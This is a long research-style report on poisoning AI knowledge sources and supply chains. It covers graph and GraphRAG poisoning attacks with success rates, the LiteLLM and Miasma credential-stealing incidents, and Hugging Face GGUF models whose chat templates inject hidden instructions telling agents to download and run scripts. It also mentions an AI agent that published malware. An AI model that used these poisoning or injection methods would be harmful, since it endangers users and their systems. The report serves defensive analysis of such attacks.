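Researchers were corrupting knowledge graphs before AI agents began querying them. *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2021) introduced an attack called ROAR, and *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Xi, Du and colleagues, 2023) developed it further. The systems they attacked learn a position for every entity in a space with hundreds of dimensions. They answer a question by finding the entities nearest to a calculated point, rather than by looking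 up stored facts.

Suppose a doctor asks what treats the illness behind a sore throat. Let φ(v) be the learned position of entity v. For each relation r, the system also learns a function ψᵣ that moves from an entity's position to where the entities related to it by r should be. It answers the question by computing

ψ_treated-by(ψ_present-in(φ(sore throat)))

and returning the entities closest to the result. This works even if the graph lacks some of the facts along the way, which is the main attraction of the method.

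The attacker adds false facts before the system learns these positions. These facts shift the positions of nearby entities so that questions containing the trigger (here, sore throat) lead to the attacker's chosen answer. None of the added facts needs to state that answer. In the medical experiment, the graph held 85,000 entities and 5.6 million facts, and the chosen answer was throat lozenges. The system ranked it among its top five answers for 10% of the treatment questions containing the trigger before the attack and for 86% afterwards. When the attacker also added misleading evidence to the questions, the figure rose to 97%.

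Accuracy on other questions fell by no more than about five percentage points. The combined attack needed only 50 to 100 false facts to reach nearly its full effect. But the treatment figure was the highest, and for diagnosis questions the poison alone brought the chosen answer into the top five only 37% of the time. The 2021 version had reported success rates above 99% in hunting for cyber threats and finding new uses for drugs, so the later results are a better guide to how much the attack varies. The attacker also needs to know a good deal about the graph. In the medical case, the attack weakened sharply once the attacker's own copy held less than about 30% of the graph's facts.

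A defender can look for added facts that fit badly with their neighbours' learned positions. When Xi and colleagues deleted the worst-fitting 30% of facts, the attack weakened, but the system's hit rate on ordinary diagnosis questions also fell from 87% to 67%, because many true facts fit badly too.

This filter does not protect the agents in *Oracle Poisoning*, because their query returns the stored entries exactly, without any learned positions, and three false entries can be consistent with one another. The agent also reads the false fact directly, so a person who inspects the query result can see which entry the conclusion came from, whereas in ROAR the false facts have been converted into thousands of numbers.

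### Poisoning the text behind a graph

Many graphs that language models query are built from text. In GraphRAG, a widely used method, a language model extracts entities and relations from a collection of documents and merges them into a graph. When a user asks a question, the system retrieves the relevant parts of the graph and a language model writes the answer from them. An attacker can poison such a graph by writing or editing a source document, without access to the database.

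An early experiment partly supports the idea that a graph gives some protection because structure is harder to fake than prose, but *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) disputes it. In the experiment, reported in *GraphRAG under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an existing attack that plants a wrong answer in the text for each question. On one question set, it succeeded 88.4% of the time against ordinary text retrieval but 57.6% against GraphRAG. The model that builds the graph often dropped the false statement when it read true ones alongside it, and the retrieval step favoured entities with many connections, which a newly invented claim lacks. *KEPo* (2026) likewise found that the planted text ends up in isolated parts of the graph that rank low in retrieval.

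Liang and colleagues then attacked the relations. If many questions depend on the same relation, one false replacement can make the answers to all of them wrong, and supporting text can give the replacement the connections it needs. This attack succeeded 89.2% of the time on the same questions and up to 98% in some settings. Each false relation affected two to four questions on average. The LightRAG study notes that it is still unclear whether this attack would keep its advantage if both attacks had the same corpus, budget and scoring.

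The false text worked best when it described the false relation as more recent than the true one. Without that claim, the success rate fell by 18.3 percentage points on average. A model cannot easily distinguish a false update from a real one, and *KEPo* also exploits this weakness by presenting falsehoods as the latest stage in a subject's development.

Small edits to existing text can do as much damage as new documents. In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed 48 words out of 94,496 and obtained the wrong answers they wanted 93.1% of the time. Their second attack, which targeted no particular question, changed 60 words out of 134,072 so that the graph-building model failed to link mentions of the same entity and split single entities into several disconnected ones. Accuracy fell from 95% to 50%. A Wikipedia editor has enough access for either attack.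 The second attack doesn't require any false sentences, so a reviewer who checks the facts might approve every edit.

In *RAG Safety*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) added false facts directly to existing graphs rather than through text, using at most 20 per question. This is the closest of the earlier attacks to *Oracle Poisoning*, but its effect was less uniform. The share of questions for which one system, RoG, gave exactly the right set of answers fell from 45.8% to 8.9%. Three other systems lost between about a fifth and a half of their exactly right answers. The false facts usually reached the language model, but it did not always use them.

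Zhao and colleagues left the true facts in the graph, where they competed with the false ones, but no entry recorded that the fake sanitiser function did not exist. The lack of a contradicting entry may largely explain why the agents accepted the function so consistently. A possible remedy is to give the agent something that can contradict the graph.

### Which defences worked

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues first recommend giving the agents' tool read-only access. A read-only database account cannot add or alter entries, so an attacker who takes over an agent's session cannot poison the graph through that session. This usually takes one configuration change, works with every model and causes no false alarms, but it does not block any other way of writing to the graph.

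**A second, independent source** worked best among the defences that change what the agent sees. The researchers gave three models both the poisoned graph and a tool that searched the source code, which did not contain the sanitiser. With the graph alone, all three had accepted the sanitiser every time. With both tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never accepted it in ten trials each, and GPT-5-mini accepted it in two of its eight valid trials. The models typically pointed out that the sources disagreed and recommended investigating.

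These samples are small. Even if the true acceptance rate were 31%, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing no acceptance in ten trials ((1 − 0.31)¹⁰). Four of Claude Sonnet 4.6's ten answers were also mixed, and the researchers did not count mixed answers as acceptance here. The fall from 100% is too large for these problems to explain, but the true rates could easily be higher than reported.

The second source has to be able to contradict the first. In an earlier follow-up, the agent could consult work records that didn't mention the sanitiser, but it kept its conclusion, reasoning that people don't record every code change. For the hospital, a second drug database that lists amoxicillin under the penicillins would contradict a false entry, but a log of recent reclassifications that doesn't mention amoxicillin would not.

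**Change history** helped only against new entries. Agents that saw the graph before and after the attack treated the newly added sanitiser as suspicious. But when the attacker changed an existing function's properties to mark it as safe and reviewed, the three models accepted the change in 96.6–100% of trials, despite seeing both versions. Because software changes often, the models treated the change as a genuine repair.

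Instructing models to verify all tool responses independently, or to treat all outside data as potentially compromised, had no measurable effect. The models acknowledged the instruction in their reasoning and then accepted the data. If they had only the graph tool, as in the main trials, they had nothing to check the data against, so a general warning might do more for an agent with a second source.

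Generic second-guessing did not help the models distinguish poisoned cases from clean ones. After each model had answered, the researchers asked it to review its evidence critically and consider whether any data might be unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then flagged 100% of both the poisoned and the clean cases, GPT-5-mini flagged 96.7% of both, and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 73.3% of both.

Asking the models whether an attacker might have planted one specific node worked much better. All three caught 96.7–100% of the poisoned cases when the data came through a tool. But the published results for this question don't include a false-alarm rate on clean data, and a model that abandons its answer whenever someone suggests forgery would score just as well. The defender also has to know which node to ask about.

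Rechecking an answer helps more when an agent can recalculate it. *When Tools Lie* (2026) tested mathematical agents by replacing the result of at most one tool call per trial with wrong values. Accuracy fell most when the agents made no checks, and a required reflection step recovered much of the loss. A mathematical agent can repeat the calculation or try another method. The fault in these trials was also temporary, whereas a poisoned graph returns the same false entry every time the agent queries it.

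### When the ingestion pipeline is the way in

A supply-chain attacker would most naturally poison a graph through its ingestion pipeline, and may not need to break in. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) describes earlier research that used GPT-2, an early language model, to write false reports about cyber threats. An extraction program accepted the reports as ordinary input and added their contents to a security knowledge graph, which then returned invented attackers and misleading warning signs.

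Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues say outsiders can attack through the pipeline, but they tested their defences only against entries written to the graph or supplied in a tool's response. The last column below is therefore inferred from how each defence works, and no experiment has confirmed it.

| Defence | Result in *Oracle Poisoning* | If the ingestion pipeline is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access for agents | Removes writing through the agent's tool | No help, since the pipeline must be able to write |
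| Second source | Acceptance fell from 100% to 0–25% | Still helps if the source does not pass through the same pipeline |
| Change history | Exposed new nodes; 96.6–100% still accepted altered properties | Little help, since false entries arrive among genuine ones; none at the first import |
| General warnings | No effect | No effect expected |
| Generic second-guessing | Flagged clean and poisoned data equally often | No help |
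| Question naming the suspect node | Caught 96.7–100% | Helps only if someone already suspects that node |

Logs of who changed the graph are also less useful when the pipeline is compromised. They can reveal an entry that someone typed in during an interactive session, because genuine entries arrive in batches from the pipeline, but a false entry written by the pipeline looks normal. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues also propose, but did not test, signing each entry to link it to its origin. A compromised pipeline that held the signing key could sign false entries too.

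Liang and colleagues tried a related idea by attaching a trust score to each passage before GraphRAG processed it. Poisoned passages received three out of five and clean ones five out of five, and the attack's success rate fell from 89.2% to 45.7%. But the researchers knew which passages they had poisoned. If an attacker corrupts a source that the hospital already trusts, the false passages will carry the full score, which will count in their favour.

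The second source is therefore the main defence from these tests that still works, but its independence needs checking. Two drug databases that both import the university's ontology will contain the same false class, so comparing them won't expose the error. A code-search tool protects an agent if it reads the original files, but not if it searches an index that the compromised pipeline built.

The comparison the hospital needs also depends on where the corruption happened. If an intruder in the pipeline changed amoxicillin's class during loading, comparing the graph with the university's release file will reveal the difference. If the release file was already wrong, the graph will match it, and only comparison with a source outside the university group can reveal the error. The hospital could run both comparisons in ordinary software after every update, and withhold answers about any drug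 on which the sources disagree until a pharmacist decides which is right.

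## Which upstream attacks have been seen in practice?

The best-documented upstream attacks of 2026 corrupted software packages and shared model files. The attackers mostly wanted passwords and access keys, and none of these attacks depended on changing what a model had learned. There is much less evidence that anyone has poisoned training data. Vandals added the best-known false entries in open knowledge bases.

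### Two attacks on LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source Python package that lets a program use more than a hundred language models through one interface. Developers usually install it from PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. LiteLLM is an attractive target because the programs that use it hold access keys for the AI services they call.

The first attack began on 19 March 2026, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, when attackers tampered with Trivy, a security scanner, so that it collected credentials. LiteLLM's build pipeline ran Trivy without pinning the version. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's two founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), reports that all the steps in the pipeline shared one environment, which also held the project's long-lived publishing credentials, so the scanner could read them. On 24 March the attackers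 uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. The malicious code was not in the project's main source code, so a customer who reviewed only that source code would not have found it.

The malware collected credentials from each machine and sent them to the attackers. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours 32 minutes, while Dholakia and Jaff say about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI ran the registry and recorded the first user report 1 hour 19 minutes after upload.

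The malicious versions had more than 119,000 downloads. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, so the share that fetched a malicious version during those 152 minutes was roughly

119,000 ÷ (1,700 × 152) ≈ 0.46.

Nearly half of the installations therefore took the newest version, just as an ontology import without a version number does. The number of victims is much less certain, because automatic build systems download the same package repeatedly. Codekeeper's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Exposed 2,500+ Organizations* takes its figure from the security company CloudSEK, which calls it reconstructed exposure and not proof that any particular organisation was breached.

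A developer discovered the attack when his computer froze. The malware ran whenever Python started, but it also started Python itself, so copies multiplied until the memory ran out. Someone would probably have noticed the attack even without this bug, contrary to what Trend Micro argues. PyPI works with researchers who regularly scan packages for malware, and a malicious version of telnyx, another package attacked in the same campaign, was first reported 1 hour 45 minutes after upload.

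*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the second attack to a mistake in May, when someone at LiteLLM published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The company removed the file but never revoked the key. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a login token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account on GitHub, the site where the project keeps its code. The attacker then stole tokens from two engineers, pointed the release system at a malicious copy of the code, and used one stolen identity to start the release and another to approve it.

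Approving a release normally required a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule that week to release fixes faster, although Wang notes that an attacker with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway. On 21 October LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version. It stayed on PyPI for about 1 hour 43 minutes, and the company took almost another hour to remove the container images.

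Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports the security company Wiz's estimate of 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be accessed with stolen Amazon cloud credentials. No affected organisation has publicly confirmed a breach.

Both attacks are firmly established, because the affected company published the details and PyPI confirmed the first attack. The early accounts were less reliable, and LiteLLM corrected some of their assumptions in its October status updates.

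### Miasma and the 73 Microsoft repositories

Miasma is a worm (a self-spreading malicious program) that spreads using credentials it steals from developers. It descends from an earlier worm that attacked package registries. LiteLLM's *Security Update* reports that in May 2026 the earlier worm published malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry, and of two packages on PyPI. One of those two was the official Python package of the AI company Mistral.

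The Microsoft case began on 19 May, when attackers uploaded three malicious versions of Microsoft's durabletask package to PyPI. According to OpenSourceMalware, a site that analyses such attacks, they did so within 35 minutes, and the package had about 417,000 downloads a month. On 5 June someone used an already compromised contributor account to add malicious files to the project's code repository. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* concludes that either nobody had replaced the account's credentials in the 17 days since the uploads or the worm had stolen them again.

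In the June attack, the new files included settings that launched a credential-stealing program when a developer opened the project's folder in a popular code editor or any of several AI coding tools. The developer didn't have to install a package. The attacker labelled the change as ordinary maintenance, gave it a false date in 2020 and marked it so that automatic checks would skip it.

GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within 105 seconds. The Hacker News (2026) described all of them as compromised, but StepSecurity's *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* describes one malicious change to one repository, after which GitHub disabled the 73. Microsoft said only that it had removed some repositories while it investigated "potential malicious content", and that it had notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded some. The evidence therefore firmly supports the compromise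 of only one repository.

Disabling the repositories also caused harm. One contained a component that other organisations' build pipelines fetch on every run, and those pipelines stopped working. Others included a project on fine-tuning language models and a widely copied example application that answers questions from documents.

NSFOCUS attributes Miasma to TeamPCP, the group that investigators also blame for the March attack on LiteLLM. The attribution is uncertain because NSFOCUS reports that the earlier worm's code became public in May, so anyone could have adapted it. NSFOCUS counts more than 473 affected packages and similar items from over 100 organisations across the whole campaign.

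### Malicious model files on Hugging Face

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public model hub, and found five malicious ones from two accounts (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*).

All five used GGUF, a file format for running language models on a personal computer. A GGUF file contains the model's weights and a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. A template can add instructions that never appear in the chat window.

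An account called Mir2k published two of the models. A Windows program for spying on a computer and controlling it remotely followed the weights at the end of each file. Ordinary loading software never reads that part of the file, so the models worked normally. The templates were harmless at first, but on 26 November the account replaced them with versions that told the model to begin every answer with a command for the user to run. The command extracted and started the hidden program.

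The three models from the other account, timdedid, worked much like a backdoor. If a user's message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a false instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script. Nearly every user eventually types those words, so the attacker did not have to deliver the trigger. The attack took only a few lines in the template, without poisoned records or a training run. A hospital that replaced the template with its own before testing such a model would have found nothing wrong.

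The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) attributes 1,946 of these to the Mir2k models and 482 to the others. Düzgün refers to the downloads as victims in the title, but also points out that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Infection required the user to run the printed command or to have given an agent permission to run commands; loading the files was not enough. Mir2k files downloaded before 26 November contained the hidden program but not the instruction that led users to start it.

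The Mir2k account uploaded its files on 22 and 24 November, and they were still available on the 27th. Cornelißen (2026) confirmed in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by the 29th. Cornelißen also found a copy of one timdedid model on Ollama, another distribution site, with 173 downloads. Its hash matched the one Düzgün had published, which shows that the file had spread but does not independently confirm what it does. The number of infected machines is unknown.

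Download counts can also be inflated. In May 2026 a fake copy of an OpenAI model reached more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026). Cyber Security News reports about 244 downloads in under an hour and considers the numbers almost certainly inflated to raise the model's rank on Hugging Face's popularity list.

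ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an AI agent that published credential-stealing models on Hugging Face on 24 November. Fourteen seconds after the first upload, the malware ran on the agent's own machine and exposed the agent's keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day. JFrog, the security company that discovered them, found no real victim.

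Software registries removed malicious packages within hours in these cases, while the Mir2k files stayed up for days. PyPI advises developers to set their installers to ignore releases less than three days old. That delay would have blocked both malicious LiteLLM releases, but it would not have been enough to block a model whose hidden program had already been online for four days when the account changed its template. Users would have to apply the delay to every later change as well as to the first upload.

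### Claims about poisoned training data

The eight-country guidance names no case to support its statement that hostile actors are already poisoning AI training data. NCSC New Zealand and its partners cite joint reporting, and separate research from 2025 that found several organisations had been victims, but they do not explain how anyone established that the data was poisoned. The statement deserves some weight because intelligence agencies may know of cases they cannot publish. But outsiders cannot check it or learn from it how the attackers got in or whether the poisoning had any effect.

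To prove that a deployed model carries a backdoor planted through its data, an investigator would have to find the trigger, reproduce the behaviour in the released model and trace it to particular training records. Outsiders can rarely do the last step, because most developers of large models do not publish their training data. The agencies' case study contains none of this evidence, so it does not establish whether such a model is in use.

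Some websites may be written for AI crawlers, and researchers disagree about how much they affect chatbots. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a large group of sites that republish pro-Russian claims in many languages and attract few human readers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in 2025 that leading chatbots often repeated the network's false claims. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested chatbots later that year and found that they rarely did. They attributed the repetition they found mainly to a shortage of reliable sources on those topics.

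Even frequent repetition of the network's false articles would not prove that it had poisoned anyone's training data. Many chatbots search the web while they answer, so a chatbot that repeats a false article may have just retrieved it. To tell which happened, a researcher would have to ask the model the same questions with search turned off. The answer also affects the repair, because a developer can block a site from search results in minutes but cannot easily remove what a model has learned from it.

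### Vandalism that reached products

False entries in open knowledge bases have reached products. In August 2018, Snapchat and other apps that used Mapbox's maps showed New York City under an antisemitic name. A vandal had renamed the city in OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-edited world map that Mapbox draws on. Volunteers had corrected the public map weeks earlier, but Mapbox had already copied the false name. Mapbox said that its software had flagged the edit but that a human reviewer had let it through by mistake.

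A few months earlier, Google's search page had listed Nazism among the ideologies of the California Republican Party, which Google blamed on vandalism of Wikipedia. In both cases the company acknowledged the error, so there is little doubt about what happened.

The Mapbox case shows that the weakness behind frontrunning poisoning exists in real systems, and that human review can fail to stop even an obviously malicious edit. The hypothetical hospital would rely on such review for changes to its drug ontology. The Mapbox vandals wanted people to see their edit, and the public noticed it at once. A drug placed in the wrong class would be harder to notice, because it would offend nobody and few users would recognise the error.

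### What goes unnoticed

Security software can watch for what malicious code does on a victim's machine, such as reading files or contacting a server, and a thief who uses stolen credentials leaves entries in login records. A false training record leaves no such traces, and its only effect may be an occasional wrong answer that looks like any other mistake by the model. NCSC New Zealand warns that the size and complexity of datasets make poisoning hard to detect, especially when the data was already corrupt at its source. A missing conclusion can be even harder to notice, as with the silent thyroid alert in Boston, a fault that nobody was trying to hide.

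Incident databases inherit this bias. OECD's *Malicious LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromises AI Developer Systems* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, gives direct harm through stolen credentials as a reason for listing the case. If a poisoned dataset made one medical answer worse, there would be no comparable event to list unless someone traced an injury to the dataset.

A simple calculation shows how little the absence of known cases can prove. If N attacks have taken place and each independently has a probability p of becoming public, the chance that none has become public is

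(1 − p)^N.

If a type of attack is rarely exposed, the public record would look much the same whether there had been no attacks or dozens. The probabilities in the following example are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. If a subtle change to data has a 1% chance of exposure, 50 attacks would leave no public case about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). If malicious code has a 90% chance of exposure, three attacks would almost certainly leave at least one public case, since the chance that all three stay hidden is 0.1³, or 0.001.

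There is still a reason to expect fewer attacks on data than on software. Stolen credentials are worth money within hours, as the October attack on LiteLLM showed, but poisoning a dataset doesn't make money that quickly. That should discourage most criminals, but it would matter less to a government, or to a company that wanted models to favour its products.

Attackers who steal credentials may also gain the access needed to corrupt data. The LiteLLM intruder had owner-level access to every repository for eleven days before publishing any malware. A maintainer of the hospital's drug ontology could install a malicious package as easily as anyone else, and the malware could steal the password that controls the next release. If the thief then deleted one axiom, the change would contain nothing for a malware scanner to detect.

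## What does a signature prove about a dataset, a model or an ontology?

If a thief deletes one axiom from the drug ontology, a malware scanner finds nothing wrong with the file, but the file's hash changes. The hospital can use the hash to detect the tampering only if it knows what the hash should be and whether the university group intended the change. Builders use hash lists, signatures, transparency logs, attestations and bills of materials to establish where a file came from and whether anyone has altered it, but these tools can't establish whether its axioms or records are true.

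### Hash lists

A hash list gives the name and hash of every file in a release. The hospital could make one when a pharmacist approves an ontology release, with a line each for the drug ontology, the chemical ontology and anything else they import. Each time the assistant starts, it recomputes the hashes and refuses to load a file that doesn't match. It can also detect a missing or extra file.

For a dataset, a single hash reveals that something has changed but not which record. A hash tree solves this. A program hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until one hash remains, called the root. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) proposes this for a dataset of labelled sound recordings. For record i, with identifier idᵢ, label yᵢ, and hashes aᵢ and fᵢ of its recording and of the features computed from it, the bottom-level hash is

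ℓᵢ = SHA-256(idᵢ ‖ yᵢ ‖ aᵢ ‖ fᵢ),

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function and ‖ means joining the items end to end. Because the label is included, changing one label changes ℓᵢ, every hash above it and the root. A tree over the hospital's 20,000 training questions would have 15 levels above the records, since 2¹⁴ < 20,000 < 2¹⁵. Anyone who knows the root could therefore check that one answer belongs to the dataset with 15 other hashes, without downloading the other 19,999 records.

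Hashes stop split-view poisoning, in which the new owner of a lapsed domain returns different images at the listed addresses. The maintainer publishes each image's hash beside its address, and the download program discards any image that doesn't match. To pass this check, the attacker would need a harmful image with the same hash as the original, and nobody knows how to make one for a modern hash function.

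The same check also discards images with harmless changes. If a website compresses its photographs or adds a small watermark, the hashes no longer match, even though a person would see the same pictures. The builder loses more of these records each year as websites are redesigned. A perceptual hash, which gives similar values to pictures that look alike, would keep them, but it would also accept an attacker's change if it was small enough.

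Hashing does not help if the content was poisoned before it was hashed. In frontrunning poisoning, the false text is already on the page when Wikimedia copies it, so a hash of the snapshot guarantees only that every developer receives the same false text. Likewise, a hash of the volunteers' dataset would not reveal any false answers already in it.

### Signatures and the keys behind them

An attacker who controls a download site can replace a file and its published hash together. A publisher can guard against this by signing the hash list with a private key that the site doesn't hold. If the university group signs each release and the hospital checks the signature, the hospital can safely download the release from any site. A hostile hub operator or the buyer of a lapsed domain can still offer a false file, but cannot sign it in the group's name.

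CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, argues that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model. That is true if customers check the signatures, but a distributor can still send an old release, whose signature remains valid. If last year's drug ontology contained an error that the university group has since corrected, a hub operator could keep supplying that version to the hospital. The hospital should also check the version number against the group's own announcements.

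A valid signature is of little use unless the customer knows who should have signed. Anyone can create a key, so an impostor can publish a model with a valid signature of their own. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows a verification command that requires the user to enter the signer's expected identity. The hospital would need a short list of who may sign each source.

Private keys can also be stolen, and a thief can use a long-lived key for years. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, reduces this risk by issuing short-lived certificates to people or build services that log in through an existing account. This leaves no permanent key to steal, but anyone who takes over the account can sign as its owner.

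### Transparency logs

A transparency log is a public list of signing events that nobody can edit unnoticed. Sigstore's log is called Rekor, and Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes its use for signed models. Each entry links a signer to the hash of the file they signed, so the log doesn't have to hold the file itself.

The log makes secret signing harder. Suppose an attacker has taken over the account of the ontology's lead maintainer and wants to send a false release to only one hospital. If the hospital accepts only signatures that appear in the log, the attacker has to leave a public entry, and the maintainer, who knows which releases are genuine, can spot it. This works only if someone watches the log, and the warning may come after the hospital has loaded the file.

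### Attestations and bills of materials

An attestation is a signed statement about how an item was produced. CoSAI distinguishes claims about a model's contents (its hash), about its origin (the process and inputs that produced it) and about its properties, such as its test score. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what a training attestation can record: the datasets and how the developer sampled them, the code, the software environment, the training settings, the hardware, and the times and results of the run. The attestation includes the finished model's hash, so nobody can attach it to a different model.

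In the hospital's case, the company that pretrained the language model could attest which data and code produced the weights. The engineer who fine-tuned the model would need to sign the new version, because fine-tuning changes the weights and the company's signature no longer matches. The new attestation could include the hashes of the original model and the 20,000 questions. CoSAI recommends signing a model both when training ends and when it is published, because an insider could alter it in between.

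An attestation about training rests on the signer's word. If a company signs a false list of datasets, the signature proves only that the company made the claim. CoSAI's remedy is for customers to stop trusting a signer who has made false claims, which helps only after someone has discovered the falsehood.

A bill of materials lists a product's components, such as its packages, models and datasets, with their versions. A builder can use it to quickly check whether a product contains a compromised component, but it does not block an attack. The hospital could have used one to find out in minutes whether any of its programs contained a malicious version of LiteLLM. NCSC New Zealand advises organisations to maintain these lists for AI systems and to prefer models whose lists include the training data sources and known limitations.

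These lists are easier to make for software than for models. A package has a definite set of dependencies, but a list of training data may contain only the entry "public web pages", which would not help anyone trace a false page. Cesarano and Monperrus add that existing attestation frameworks cannot properly represent the ancestry of AI models, which may have several parents from different organisations. An ontology is closer to software because its import statements already identify the ontologies it uses. The hospital could follow them and record the version and hash of each file.

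### OpenSSF Model Signing

A model usually has several files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. If a publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine validly signed files from different releases. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, therefore developed a format that covers all of a model's files with one signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that lists the hash of every file in the bundle, which can include datasets. The format works with ordinary keys, an organisation's own certificates or Sigstore. When the format was published, details of the training data, the model version and the hardware were planned but not yet included.

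The signature protects only the listed files. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) point out that builders routinely verify weights but often leave the surrounding scripts, prompt templates and settings unprotected. These files also affect what users see. Signing them would stop other people from changing them, but it would not have stopped the Mir2k account on Hugging Face, which replaced the templates in its own models and could have signed the new versions.

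Some model hubs officially support signing, but it is unclear how many models are signed. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the software in April 2025, and the format followed in June. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. HiddenLayer, which helped to develop the format, reports that Google's Kaggle is also adopting it. Neither company reports what share of models in general are signed.

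*Claimed or Attested?* (2026) examined 5.87 billion commits, which are recorded changes to source code, and found signatures on 17.59% of them. This suggests that signing tools can exist for years without most people using them, although the comparison is loose because signing a commit differs from signing a finished model.

Customers also have to check the signatures. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company's deployment software automatically compares downloaded files with their expected hashes, but users have to verify the signature separately. The automatic check detects a damaged download, but it would not detect tampering by a hub operator who had replaced both the files and the expected hashes.

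### The cost of checking with Sentry

Large files take time to hash. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion weights. They wanted builders to be able to repeat the check before every use, because an insider can alter a file after it has been downloaded and verified. They cite an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, who sabotaged the company's internal models. Their system, Sentry, computes the hashes on the graphics card (GPU) while the model or dataset loads.

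Sentry hashed models up to 269 times faster than the processor with the SHA-3 hash function. On the same graphics card, it was at most 30 times faster with the more common SHA-256, which many processors have special instructions for. The processor program also hashed the model from beginning to end, whereas CoSAI describes hashing the files of a large model in parallel. Sentry's advantage over a well-designed processor program would probably be smaller.

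For datasets, Gan and Ghodsi measured how much of the total loading and preparation time went on checking. With 32 records in each batch, the results were:

| Dataset | Checking on a processor | Checking with Sentry | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (50,000 small images) | 41% | 13% | 6.5% |
| Hellaswag (40,000 texts) | 76% | 5% | 5% |

These costs are low enough for routine use. But GPT2-XL was the largest model tested, and many current models are far larger.

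Training programs shuffle their records, so Sentry uses a hash that doesn't depend on the order. It treats each record's hash h(r) as a list of numbers and adds the lists together. For a dataset S, the total is

H(S) = Σ h(r) mod q, over all records r in S,

where "mod q" means that each number wraps round to zero when it reaches q. A maintainer who removes one record can subtract its hash from the total without hashing the rest again. Such sums are easier to forge than ordinary hashes unless they are very long, and Sentry's are 64 bytes, so they deserve a specialist's review before anyone relies on them.

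Sentry can compare the total with the signed value only after every batch has passed through. By then, the model may already have trained on a poisoned record, in which case the builder would have to discard that run. The *Poisoned Acoustics* design avoids this problem by checking the root before loading any data, though this delays the start of training. Both designs assume that the signer was honest and had good data.

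### Signing an ontology or a single fact

The OpenSSF format can cover any collection of files, so the university group could use it for its drug ontology. The signed list also has to cover the imported chemical ontology, just as pinning does.

The axioms in an ontology or knowledge graph can be written in a different order or notation, which changes the file's hash but not its meaning. Model files rarely have this problem. In 2024 the World Wide Web Consortium published a standard method for putting graph data into one fixed form before hashing it. A hospital could use it to confirm that two differently arranged files contain the same statements.

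Some researchers, mainly in the life sciences, also publish single claims as nanopublications. A nanopublication is a very small graph that holds a claim, its source and details of who published it. Its web address can contain a hash of its contents, and the publisher can sign it. If the fact that amoxicillin is a penicillin came as a signed nanopublication, the hospital could check who had stated it even after it had passed through several databases.

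Signing facts one by one leaves deletions undetected. If an attacker removes the signed statement about amoxicillin, every remaining statement still has a valid signature. The hospital would also need a signature over the complete set, such as a signed hash-tree root.

### Valid attestations on 84 malicious packages

On 11 May 2026, an attacker published malicious TanStack packages with genuine attestations. TanStack is a collection of open-source tools for building web applications, distributed through npm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* cites an estimate that one of the packages is downloaded more than 12 million times a week.

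TanStack published its own account the same day, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces. The attack combined three weaknesses in the project's automatic build system on GitHub:

1. **The system ran a stranger's code with too much access.** Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project. TanStack automatically built certain proposals to measure their effect on the size of its packages, without waiting for a maintainer's approval. A maintainer had tried to limit this process to reading, but GitHub's restriction did not cover the cache, a store of downloaded components that later builds reuse to save time.
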